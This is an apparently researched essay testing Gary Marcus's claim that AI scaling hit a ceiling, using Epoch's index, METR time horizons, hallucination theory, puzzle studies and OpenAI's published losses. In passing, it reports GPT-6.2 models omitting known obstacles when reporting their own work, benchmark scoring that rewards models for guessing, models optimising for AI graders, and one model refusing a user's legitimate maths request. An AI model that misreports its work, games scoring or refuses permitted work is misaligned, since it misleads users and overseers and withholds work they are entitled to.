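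Marcus thought the reports settled the matter. His *CONFIRMED* (November 2024) argued that everyone was landing in more or less the same place, so no company had a lasting advantage and price wars would follow. It quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said on a podcast that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Others accepted the reports but not Marcus's conclusion. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* judged the reports technically accurate but easy to misread. Sophie Lebrecht of the Allen Institute for AI told Tech Brew that performance looked saturated in pretraining but that post-training still had a lot of room for improvement.

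### GPT-4.5, Llama 4, Grok and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Also in February, Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 3, which used 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still made basic mistakes. Meta's Llama 4 followed in April, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August.

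In a New York Times essay that September, Marcus cited GPT-5, Llama 4 and Grok 4 as modest improvements despite massive scale-ups, according to a summary written by ChatGPT in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach puts Marcus's view another way, saying that the leaps from GPT-1 to GPT-4 were obvious without a benchmark, while the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took careful measurement to see.

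Epoch's index is such a measurement. Epoch AI built it because most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, so no single test can compare GPT-4 with a model from 2026. The method assumes that each model has one capability value, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a steepness, k. A logistic curve gives the expected score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Software estimates all the capability and difficulty values together from the scores of models that took overlapping sets of tests, so harder benchmarks can still separate models that score near the maximum on easier ones. Epoch AI sets the arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It reports that when the index launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

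| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 |
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 139.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |

By this measure, the models did not reach the same level. Llama 4 scored seventeen points below GPT-5, a gap equal to more than three doublings of the time horizon at Epoch's rate. Llama 4 disappointed people because it fell short of its rivals. It scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the previous December. One company's failure to match its competitors is little evidence of a ceiling on all of them.

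GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 and was the best model yet among those that answer without reasoning first. But OpenAI had already released o1, which does reason first and scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5. Anyone choosing between the two in February 2025 could reasonably find GPT-4.5 disappointing, despite its substantial improvement over GPT-4.

GPT-5 probably seemed a small step for a similar reason. It scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, which scored only 13 points higher than the oldest GPT-3.5 in Epoch's table. But OpenAI had released a dozen models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the last big one, o3-pro, was two months old and scored only 2.5 points lower than GPT-5. Marcus could fairly answer that the 24 points took 29 months, but slow progress would not mean that OpenAI had reached a ceiling.

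### How much larger the models were

The table can't show what the extra compute bought, because the companies had scaled up by less than Marcus's argument supposes. According to Transformer, each earlier GPT generation was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before it. To keep up that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining. Epoch AI estimates instead that it used less than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 therefore can't be an example of an enormous pretraining run that achieved little, since OpenAI never made that run. (The author of the Transformer article discloses a partner at Google DeepMind, and copy-edited the Epoch update that the article relies on.)

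Transformer's explanation is that OpenAI didn't have enough chips. A leak suggests the company trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Their successors, H100s, are about three times as good, so a run a hundred times larger would take about 800,000 of them for the same three months. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips of all kinds at the start of 2025. Even a run of 10²⁷ operations would have needed at least 200,000 by his estimate, and about 400,000 if GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. By one estimate, OpenAI was using 44% of its compute to serve users, and it needed more for experiments.

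The chip shortage is only a partial answer to Marcus, because OpenAI could have waited a year and trained a much bigger model. Instead, it decided that a reasoning model with less pretraining was the better product for the summer of 2025. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that the decision came down to economics. OpenAI's choice is therefore evidence that pretraining offered a worse financial return than the alternatives that year, but it is much weaker evidence that a larger run would have failed.

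Grok 4 is a better example for Marcus. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any other model to date, yet it wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some estimates put its compute at 10²⁷ operations, which Transformer considers dubious, and others are closer to 10²⁶. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, the lower figure is only a fivefold increase. By the corrected DeepMind formula, five times the compute removes about a quarter of the reducible loss, if the developer divides it well between model size and data. A seventyfold increase, like the ones between earlier GPT generations, removes more than half. Another GPT-4-sized leap would therefore have been more than the scaling law predicted for Grok 4.

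Lohn thinks Grok 4 failed to beat rivals that had used less compute because xAI "tried to brute force their way to a result" and lacked its competitors' better algorithms. This is plausible. If algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, the estimate given in Forethought's essay, then a company whose methods are eighteen months behind needs about five times the compute to match its rivals. Lohn's explanation also partly supports Marcus's view, because it implies that compute alone was no longer enough to put a company ahead.

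### Why rivals stay close together

Even if every company had scaled up enormously and then reached similar performance, a limit of the method would be only one possible explanation. The companies share most of what goes into a model. They train on much of the same public text, so they run short of it at about the same time. They also rely heavily on chips from Nvidia, so they can do training runs of a given size at about the same time. Researchers take their knowledge from one company to another, as Amodei did. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, came from DeepMind. Marcus himself wrote in 2025 that "everybody knows basically the same recipe".

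Companies can narrow the gap further through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's better model. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation in November 2026, so the company evidently considers this a real problem. Distillation helps a follower catch up with the leader, whatever level the leader has reached.

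Scores may be close partly because the tests are saturated. Developers also target the same well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. The scores may therefore understate how far those models trail the leaders.

Shared text, chips, staff and tests would all keep the companies close together at any level of quality. A limit of the method would keep them close together at one level. The way to tell these apart is to look at the same companies again later. The table below takes each company's best score in Epoch's data at three dates:

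| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of May 2024 | 128.8 | 126.5 | 127.2 | 122.6 | none listed |
| End of August 2025 | 150.0 | 144.4 | 145.8 | 133.0 | 146.9 |
| End of July 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 154.6 | 154.3 | 153.9 |

Meta's Llama 4 was the weakest of the five in August 2025, but it scored higher than any of these companies' models had in May 2024. By July 2026 the weakest of the five, xAI's Grok 4.5, scored higher than GPT-5. The spread among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grew from about 2 points in May 2024 to about 8 in July 2026, while the best score rose by 34 points.

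Shared data remains a difficult case because it's compatible with part of Marcus's conclusion. If all the companies had run out of text at the same time and had nothing else to scale, their models would have stopped improving at the same time. A later section discusses whether they have run out. The rising scores show only that whatever the companies ran short of in 2024 did not stop them from improving their models.

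### The puzzles Marcus chose

Connections is an unusually fair test of his claim, since he picked it himself, explained that it had no ceiling problem and said what a good human score would be. For several more months, the results supported him. Mazur's *NYT Connections LLM Benchmark* enlarged the set to 436 puzzles, on which GPT-4 Turbo scored 28.3, the newest GPT-4o 27.9 and Meta's largest model of the time, Llama 3.1 405B, 26.3. These three models from two companies scored within two points of each other and about sixty points below a bright human. Stony Brook University's *New York Times Connections Game Defeats the Best AI Models* (2024) reports much the same result under a stricter rule. In that study, by researchers at Stony Brook and Columbia universities, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully solved only 18% of more than 400 games.

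But OpenAI had already released o1-preview in September 2024, five months after Marcus's post, and it scored 87.1 on Mazur's test. By February 2025 its successor o1 had reached 90.7, about what Marcus expected of bright people. Mazur (2025) then made the puzzles harder by adding up to four trick words to each, and o1 at its strongest setting scored 82.5. He also scored the newest 100 puzzles separately to check whether models had memorised published answers. On those, o1-pro scored 81.5 and GPT-4.5 scored 33.2. A year later, according to *GLM-5 Becomes Top Open-Weights Model on Extended NYT Connections Benchmark*, two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking, scored 81.8 and 78.3.

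OpenAI built the o1 models by adding further training to base models like GPT-4, as Hu and Tong reported. So a base model of roughly the same class could lead to a score of 28 or 87, depending on what OpenAI did with it afterwards. Scores did cluster in the high twenties, but that was not a ceiling even for models of that size. The GPT-4.5 result is more favourable to Marcus, because OpenAI had scaled up that model's pretraining and it still did far worse on these puzzles than o1-pro.

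### How fast the level has risen

Epoch AI's broader index shows a similar split. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning improved by only 6. The slower rate is based on models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, where Epoch's series of leading models without reasoning ends. It doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because those models also went through post-training, and the base models inside later reasoning systems may have improved too.

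In a separate analysis of data up to late 2025, Epoch AI found that growth in the best score had sped up by 90%, and dated the change to April 2024, the month Marcus announced diminishing returns. He could hardly have seen the change at the time, because the trend was based on a few releases and a line fitted through the previous year would have been nearly flat.

The evidence for the speed-up has limits. Equal steps on the index count as equal gains only because its formula is built on that assumption. Epoch AI found the acceleration in several measures, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify, and says the analysis needs more tests outside programming and mathematics, where reasoning models are particularly good. If most of the available tests favour what companies have recently trained for, several indexes can show the same acceleration without confirming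 one another. Even if the speed-up isn't real, a ceiling would require scores to have stopped rising altogether.

METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is one of those other measures. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to how long the tasks took people. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and about 214 minutes for GPT-5, a sixtyfold increase between two models that Marcus considers marginally different. Epoch AI finds that the horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

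Since then the measure has developed a problem similar to MMLU's. Once a model can do nearly every task in the test suite, the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, and its position depends on how METR extends the curve. In May 2026 METR said that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and by then it had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR had also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That change is small compared with the sixtyfold total growth, but it could affect whether the latest model appears ahead of or behind the trend.

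The result also depends on the success rate chosen. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was slightly above the trend line at a 50% success rate but on or slightly below it at 80%. The difference at 50% was well within the margin of error. These results give no sign of a stall and little sign of a new acceleration.

### Level again, at a higher score

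The leading companies have since drawn level again. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that publishes its own index of model quality, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score. In November, Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead that index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month, Zvi noted that Fable 5.2 kept its lead only at its maximum setting, and that at a more reasonable setting the leading models were tied at 62. He also reported that the new Astra matched Fable on Epoch's index. Epoch had given the original GPT-6 Astra 167 in September, about 41 points more than GPT-4.

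Taken alone, the November results would support the argument in Marcus's 2024 post, since rival models were at the same level and none was decisively ahead. So would the reviews of GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi found that most of the feedback was negative, and at the software and media company Every, nobody who tried the model switched back to it. Users complained mainly that it misjudged what they wanted. These complaints are good evidence that benchmark scores leave out things people care about, but a poor reception doesn't show that progress has stopped. GPT-4.5 was also poorly received, and the models that followed it were much better.

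Marcus's commercial prediction has held up better than his prediction of a ceiling. He expected that companies with equally good models would have to compete on price, and they do compete on cost. Artificial Analysis calculated that GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1 at $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1. A customer who can get the same quality for less than half the money has little reason to stay with the more expensive model. Whether the companies can earn back their investment under those conditions is a question about financial returns.

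### Marcus's reply

Marcus argues that the rising scores came from something other than what he had criticised. In February 2025 he called reasoning at the time of use "a new thing to try to scale", and said companies had turned to it because more data and compute no longer brought the massive returns they once did. He expected it to help for a while on some kinds of problems. But everyone was demonstrating it on mathematics and coding, where a company can generate large amounts of verified data, and he doubted that it would work as well in the open-ended real world. Later that year, before GPT-5 came out, he maintained in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* that scaling had run out and that models still didn't reason reliably.

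This is reasonable as a claim about pretraining alone. It fits the slower progress of models without reasoning, GPT-4.5's reception and low score on Connections, and Sutskever's statement. But in his April 2024 post, Marcus wrote that language models in general were reaching diminishing returns, citing as evidence a puzzle that a language model would largely master within months. The reply also makes the position harder to test, because any later improvement can be credited to a new method instead of scaling. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also use compute, and companies have scaled up both.

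It is also unclear whether pretraining has stopped contributing. In its product announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the gains of its 2026 flagship to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but doesn't say how much each part added.

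## Failures that every company's models share

Marcus's argument from convergence also concerns faults. In November 2024 he said the core claim of his 2022 essay was that pure scaling would not solve hallucinations or abstraction. Rising scores don't refute this, because a model can improve on average and still keep a particular weakness.

The history of any one fault could go three ways:

- Its rate falls as models grow and improve.
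- Its rate stays flat.
- It becomes rare on familiar tasks and returns on unfamiliar ones.

A fault that returns on new tasks is the easiest to miss, because benchmarks stop being new once developers train with them in mind. Marcus's claim holds only if the faults persist or return, and if they come from the method itself rather than from a training habit that all the companies happen to share.

### Why models make things up

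*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and gives examples from three companies' models. DeepSeek-V3, asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. When asked for the title of his dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title.

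Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI. Their explanation has one part for pretraining and another for what comes after it.

The pretraining analysis treats a model as a list of plausible statements, some valid and the rest errors, with a probability attached to each. It assumes, generously, that the training text contains no errors. It then uses the model as a judge that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The judge is tested on half real statements and half randomly chosen errors.

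Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a fraction f of all the errors. The model gives each of those more than 1/|E| of its probability, so it must generate one of them more than a fraction f of the time. But errors make up only half of the judge's test, so its score there suffers by only f/2. The model therefore makes mistakes in writing at about twice the rate at which it makes them in judging. The full result is

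error rate ≥ 2 × (judging error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid answers. For a birthday there are two, the right date and "I don't know", against 364 wrong dates, so this term is only about 0.5%. A model that misjudges 10% of birthday claims will get at least 19.5% wrong when it writes them, less δ.

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often real statements fall above the judge's threshold and how often the model's own statements do. If the two differ, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by some factor would lower the loss. Pretraining lowers the loss, so it tends to make δ small. The bound therefore applies more firmly to a base model the better pretraining has lowered its loss.

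Birthdays are hard for a model to judge because they follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The proven minimum is lower than this share by a correction that shrinks as the data grows, from about 12 percentage points with a million examples to 1.5 with a hundred million. More text helps with any fact it repeats, but it also adds new people whose birthdays appear only once, for example in an obituary. So this account gives no reason to expect scale alone to bring the error rate to zero.

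According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, had no notion of truth beyond what the source documents contain. Under its definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version avoids this by starting with statements divided into valid ones and errors.

### Why further training doesn't stop it

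Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think it mostly doesn't, because companies tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten popular evaluations they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

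Two hypothetical models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first leaves the other 40 blank, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. With one point per correct answer, the second wins 64 to 60 despite giving 36 wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, the first wins 60 to 28.

The paper proposes stating a penalty like this in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining would earn zero. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. If the model is 90% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as from abstaining, so answering raises its expected score only when it is more than 90% sure.

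This account of the incentives is sound, but it also suits OpenAI to put much of the blame on how the whole field grades its models. The paper reports no model trained under the new scoring, so it doesn't show how much hallucination would remain.

### How often it happens

A hallucination rate depends on how the test counts refusals to answer. A model that refuses every question has a rate of zero. The guesser above was wrong on 36% of all questions, but on 90% of those it didn't know.

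For its leaderboard, the company Vectara has models summarise the same short news articles and counts the summaries that contain information not in the article. It records refusals separately. According to TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information*, the rates in August 2025 were 0.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini, 2.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.1, 4.6% for Llama 4 Maverick and 4.8% for Grok 4. All five companies' models added information, though the highest of these rates was six times the lowest.

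Newer or larger models didn't reliably do better on this test. GPT-5 and the much older GPT-4o both had rates between 1.2% and 1.5%, and Google's model, at 2.6%, did worse than an earlier experimental version, at 1.1%. But summarising is an easy case because the facts are on the page, and results can differ when models answer questions from memory. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the Kalai paper, says that GPT-5 still hallucinates, but significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons.

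These are all 2025 models. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal assignments, provides indirect evidence about the models of late 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that, on its main measure, the benchmark gives no points to work that gets an important fact wrong, for instance by making up a citation. A model can therefore gain by leaving out a citation it isn't sure of, although submitting nothing also earns no credit. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. Submissions can also fail because they miss requirements, so the pass rate doesn't show how many of Fable's failures involved invented material.

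A related fault got worse in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, which were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work, according to the company's safety report, quoted by Zvi. A user who is told that a job is finished, but not that part of it failed, is misled much as if the model had invented a fact.

### Is there a principled solution?

Marcus wrote in 2024 that there is "no principled solution to hallucinations" in systems that use only the statistics of language and have no explicit representation of facts or explicit tools for reasoning over them.

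Marcus and Kalai and colleagues largely agree about base models but disagree about what follows. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and they describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers from a database of questions and answers, uses a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This shows that a language system can avoid the problem, but it doesn't refute Marcus, because the database and calculator are the explicit facts and tools that he said were missing.

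The confidence target is a better answer to Marcus. A model can abstain at the right times without a database if it can estimate reasonably well how likely it is to be right, and base models seem able to do this. The paper reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, whose stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. So learning the statistics of language can give a model information about its own uncertainty, and later training can make that information less accurate. That counts against the word "principled" in Marcus's claim, but the measured rates support his claim in practice, since no company had eliminated the fault.

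Letting models search the web reduces hallucination but doesn't change the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing.

### Apple's puzzles

Marcus's other example was abstraction. The best-known test of it is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which used four puzzles that can be made harder step by step without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of counters, and in Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

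"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models from OpenAI (o3-mini), DeepSeek (R1 and a smaller model derived from it) and Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on puzzles, using a simulator to check every move. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. On easy versions of the puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium versions, but on hard ones every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. The collapse began at seven or eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi, at around four counters a side for Checker Jumping, and at three pairs for River Crossing, which takes only 11 moves.

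Two results were more surprising than the collapse. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, even though most of their budget was unused. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, so that they only had to follow it, didn't help.

### What the critics got right

The quickest reply to Apple's paper was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Lawsen says was written mostly by the model Claude Opus. It showed that Apple had marked models down for failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. Apple had kept the boat at three seats while raising the number of pairs, and with three seats the puzzle can't be solved for more than five pairs. Apple's revised version drops those cases and rightly points out that the models were already failing at three pairs.

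His own figures contradict his other objection, that a long solution might not fit in the model's output. At about ten tokens a move, eight disks take some 2,550 tokens and twelve take about 41,000, so the collapse came far below the limit. He then suggested that the models chose to stop early, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". But Apple found that the first illegal move on eight disks typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and stopping early wouldn't cause an illegal move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached that limit.

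Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, and reported very high accuracy, though from too few trials to be sure. The program is a textbook exercise. The models evidently knew the method, but that doesn't explain why they couldn't carry out the steps themselves.

Sinha and colleagues think the failures lie in execution, since the models follow the right plan for many moves before they slip. If a slip is equally likely at every move, the chance of a perfect solution is:

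| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | over 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

Each added disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant error rate per move can make accuracy appear to collapse suddenly as disks are added. The collapse alone therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped reasoning.

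A constant error rate per move doesn't explain all of Apple's results. A model that usually fails after 40 moves has an error rate of about 2.5% per move, and at that rate it would solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. The model also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, and it failed the three-pair River Crossing puzzle, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. If so, the error rate falls as tasks become more familiar.

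### The same puzzles with later models

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council gave both disputed puzzles to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, restarting from the current position, so that the length of the answer couldn't be the obstacle. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving the same disks back and forth.

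Gemini handled 100 pairs on versions of River Crossing that have a solution. This isn't a complete reversal, because those versions had a boat with four seats, which makes the puzzle easy at any size. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and nobody is ever separated from their agent. Repeating this moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings. No such routine exists with three seats, where four or five pairs were the hardest cases in the study. The model could repeat a simple rule through a long solution, but it had trouble when it had to search for a solution.

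*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) describes a larger test of six models from six companies, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku and the Rubik's Cube. It again found sharp drops, often of more than 50%, and reports that longer reasoning didn't reliably help and that skill at one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

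The drops are good evidence that the fault persists in models newer than those Apple tested. They are weaker evidence that the models rely on brittle shortcuts. Utsho and colleagues assume that real reasoning would decline gradually with difficulty, but their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, used in the table above, gives a steep decline for any solver that makes occasional mistakes. They also define the collapse point as where accuracy drops fastest, so any declining curve has one. The failure to carry over between puzzles is harder to explain without brittle shortcuts.

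### Familiar puzzles, new rules

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) looked for shortcuts by testing models on 149 puzzles built on familiar ones, where a remembered solution can mislead. Three people marked the answers. OpenAI's o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%. With so few puzzles, these differences could be due to chance, which makes this a clear example of a weakness shared by three companies' models.

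The weakness varies between models, however. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 29.5%, half of o3's score. The models also failed on partly different puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model answering without reasoning, solved 25 that Claude Sonnet 4 missed, and at least one of the two solved 106 of the 149 (71%).

By July 2026 researchers were testing the same question in agents, models that act through software tools. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) switched the correct group of tools partway through a job. When the switch was to a group that hadn't been correct before, Claude Opus 4.8 kept using other groups as well, and the correct group's share of its tool use was only 0.34. When the switch was back to an earlier group, the share was 0.97. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved the same way with a new group but returned to an earlier one less cleanly.

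The gap between 0.34 and 0.97 is consistent with a fault that reappears when models face something new, and models from two rival companies show it. But the Claude figures come from only six runs, and trying several tools may be a sensible precaution when the rule is unknown.

### Very hard problems and simple requests

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged this unevenness in 2026, R&D World reports. He called current models "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks but still struggling with some that any person can do. The same article quotes Marcus's usual explanation, from a talk at the Royal Society in October 2025, that the models often have trouble outside what they were trained on.

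GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, is an example. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it the best model in the world for scientists and puts it 9 percentage points above its predecessor on a test of scientific work at the command line. One user told Zvi that it had finished a mathematics project he had been pursuing with Claude Opus 5.5 for two months, and another said it proved things that Opus could not. But Zvi thinks it has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought models no longer had. Testers at Every found that it stopped too early when asked to build a complete program. A user who liked its mathematics said it had at first flatly refused to do what he asked. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

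Models show the same unevenness in office work. On a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would mean about 91% accuracy on a single attempt, which is impressive but not good enough to leave its answers unchecked.

User reports are a poor sample, and one measurement conflicts with them. On the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark, Astra scored 37.6% against 9.3% for Fable 5.2, largely because it asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports independent researchers' warning that the earlier GPT-6 Astra's record scores depended on heavy optimisation of the prompts. If so, customers who worded their requests casually got worse performance than those scores showed.

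Misreading requests varies more between companies' models than hallucination does. One programmer who mainly uses Astra rated it equal to the leading Claude models in intelligence, worse in judgement and better at writing clearly. The refusals that annoyed the mathematics user disappeared after an update. A fault that differs between companies and changes within weeks is probably a product of recent training. Zvi suspects the part that uses AI graders, because Astra seems very good at producing what they rate highly, which may not be what the user meant.

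### A limit of the method or a habit of training

Kalai and colleagues give an example of a true limit. In the 1980s and 1990s, most language models were trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. Such a model cannot tell apart the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind" when it must choose between "her" and "his", because the two previous words are "out of" in both. It must therefore be wrong at least half the time on this pair, whatever it has learned. Every laboratory's trigram model had this fault, and no amount of data would have removed it. The fault came from the two-word window, and was fixed by letting models see more of the sentence while still predicting the next word.

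Models from three companies also failed at counting letters. Further training fixed this apparent limit in DeepSeek's case without replacing the underlying model. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Meta's assistant and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with answers as high as 7. The models receive the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. But DeepSeek-R1, which Apple's team treats as the reasoning version of V3, spells the word out in its chain of thought and counts reliably.

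So shared failures across companies can't settle the matter. That requires changing the training while holding the method fixed. For hallucination, researchers could train and grade a model with stated confidence targets, then measure how often it is wrong when it claims to be 90% sure. If that rate stayed well above 10%, Marcus would have good evidence that the cause is more fundamental than the grading. His case is stronger for unfamiliar puzzles, where nobody has an equally clear remedy to test.

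## What the prediction error of successive models shows

On 22 November 2026, two years after the reports of a plateau, OpenAI published the losses of its base models, from GPT-3.5 to one it had not yet released. The losses barely changed between early 2023 and late 2025, then fell steeply. People who think pretraining hit a plateau and people who think it still works can both cite these results.

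### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested how well each base model predicted the next token in a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Because the snapshot stays the same, scores from 2023 and 2026 are comparable, at least in principle. Private code is also less likely than a public web page to have ended up in the training data by accident. Jakub Pachocki, who wrote the post, chose this dataset because OpenAI relies on it most, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports. He concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of models as old as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

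Pachocki calls a base model a compressor. A program can use a model's predictions to shrink a file, encoding each token in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so better predictions make smaller files. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the model's developers also saw it as a compressor and preferred loss to benchmark scores as their main measure.

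The table below converts the published losses into other units. It includes the result of Microsoft's test of its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on the same code.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Size of a million tokens of code, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | 179 kB |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | 164 kB |
| MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% | 148 kB |
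| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | 137 kB |
| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | 123 to 126 kB |

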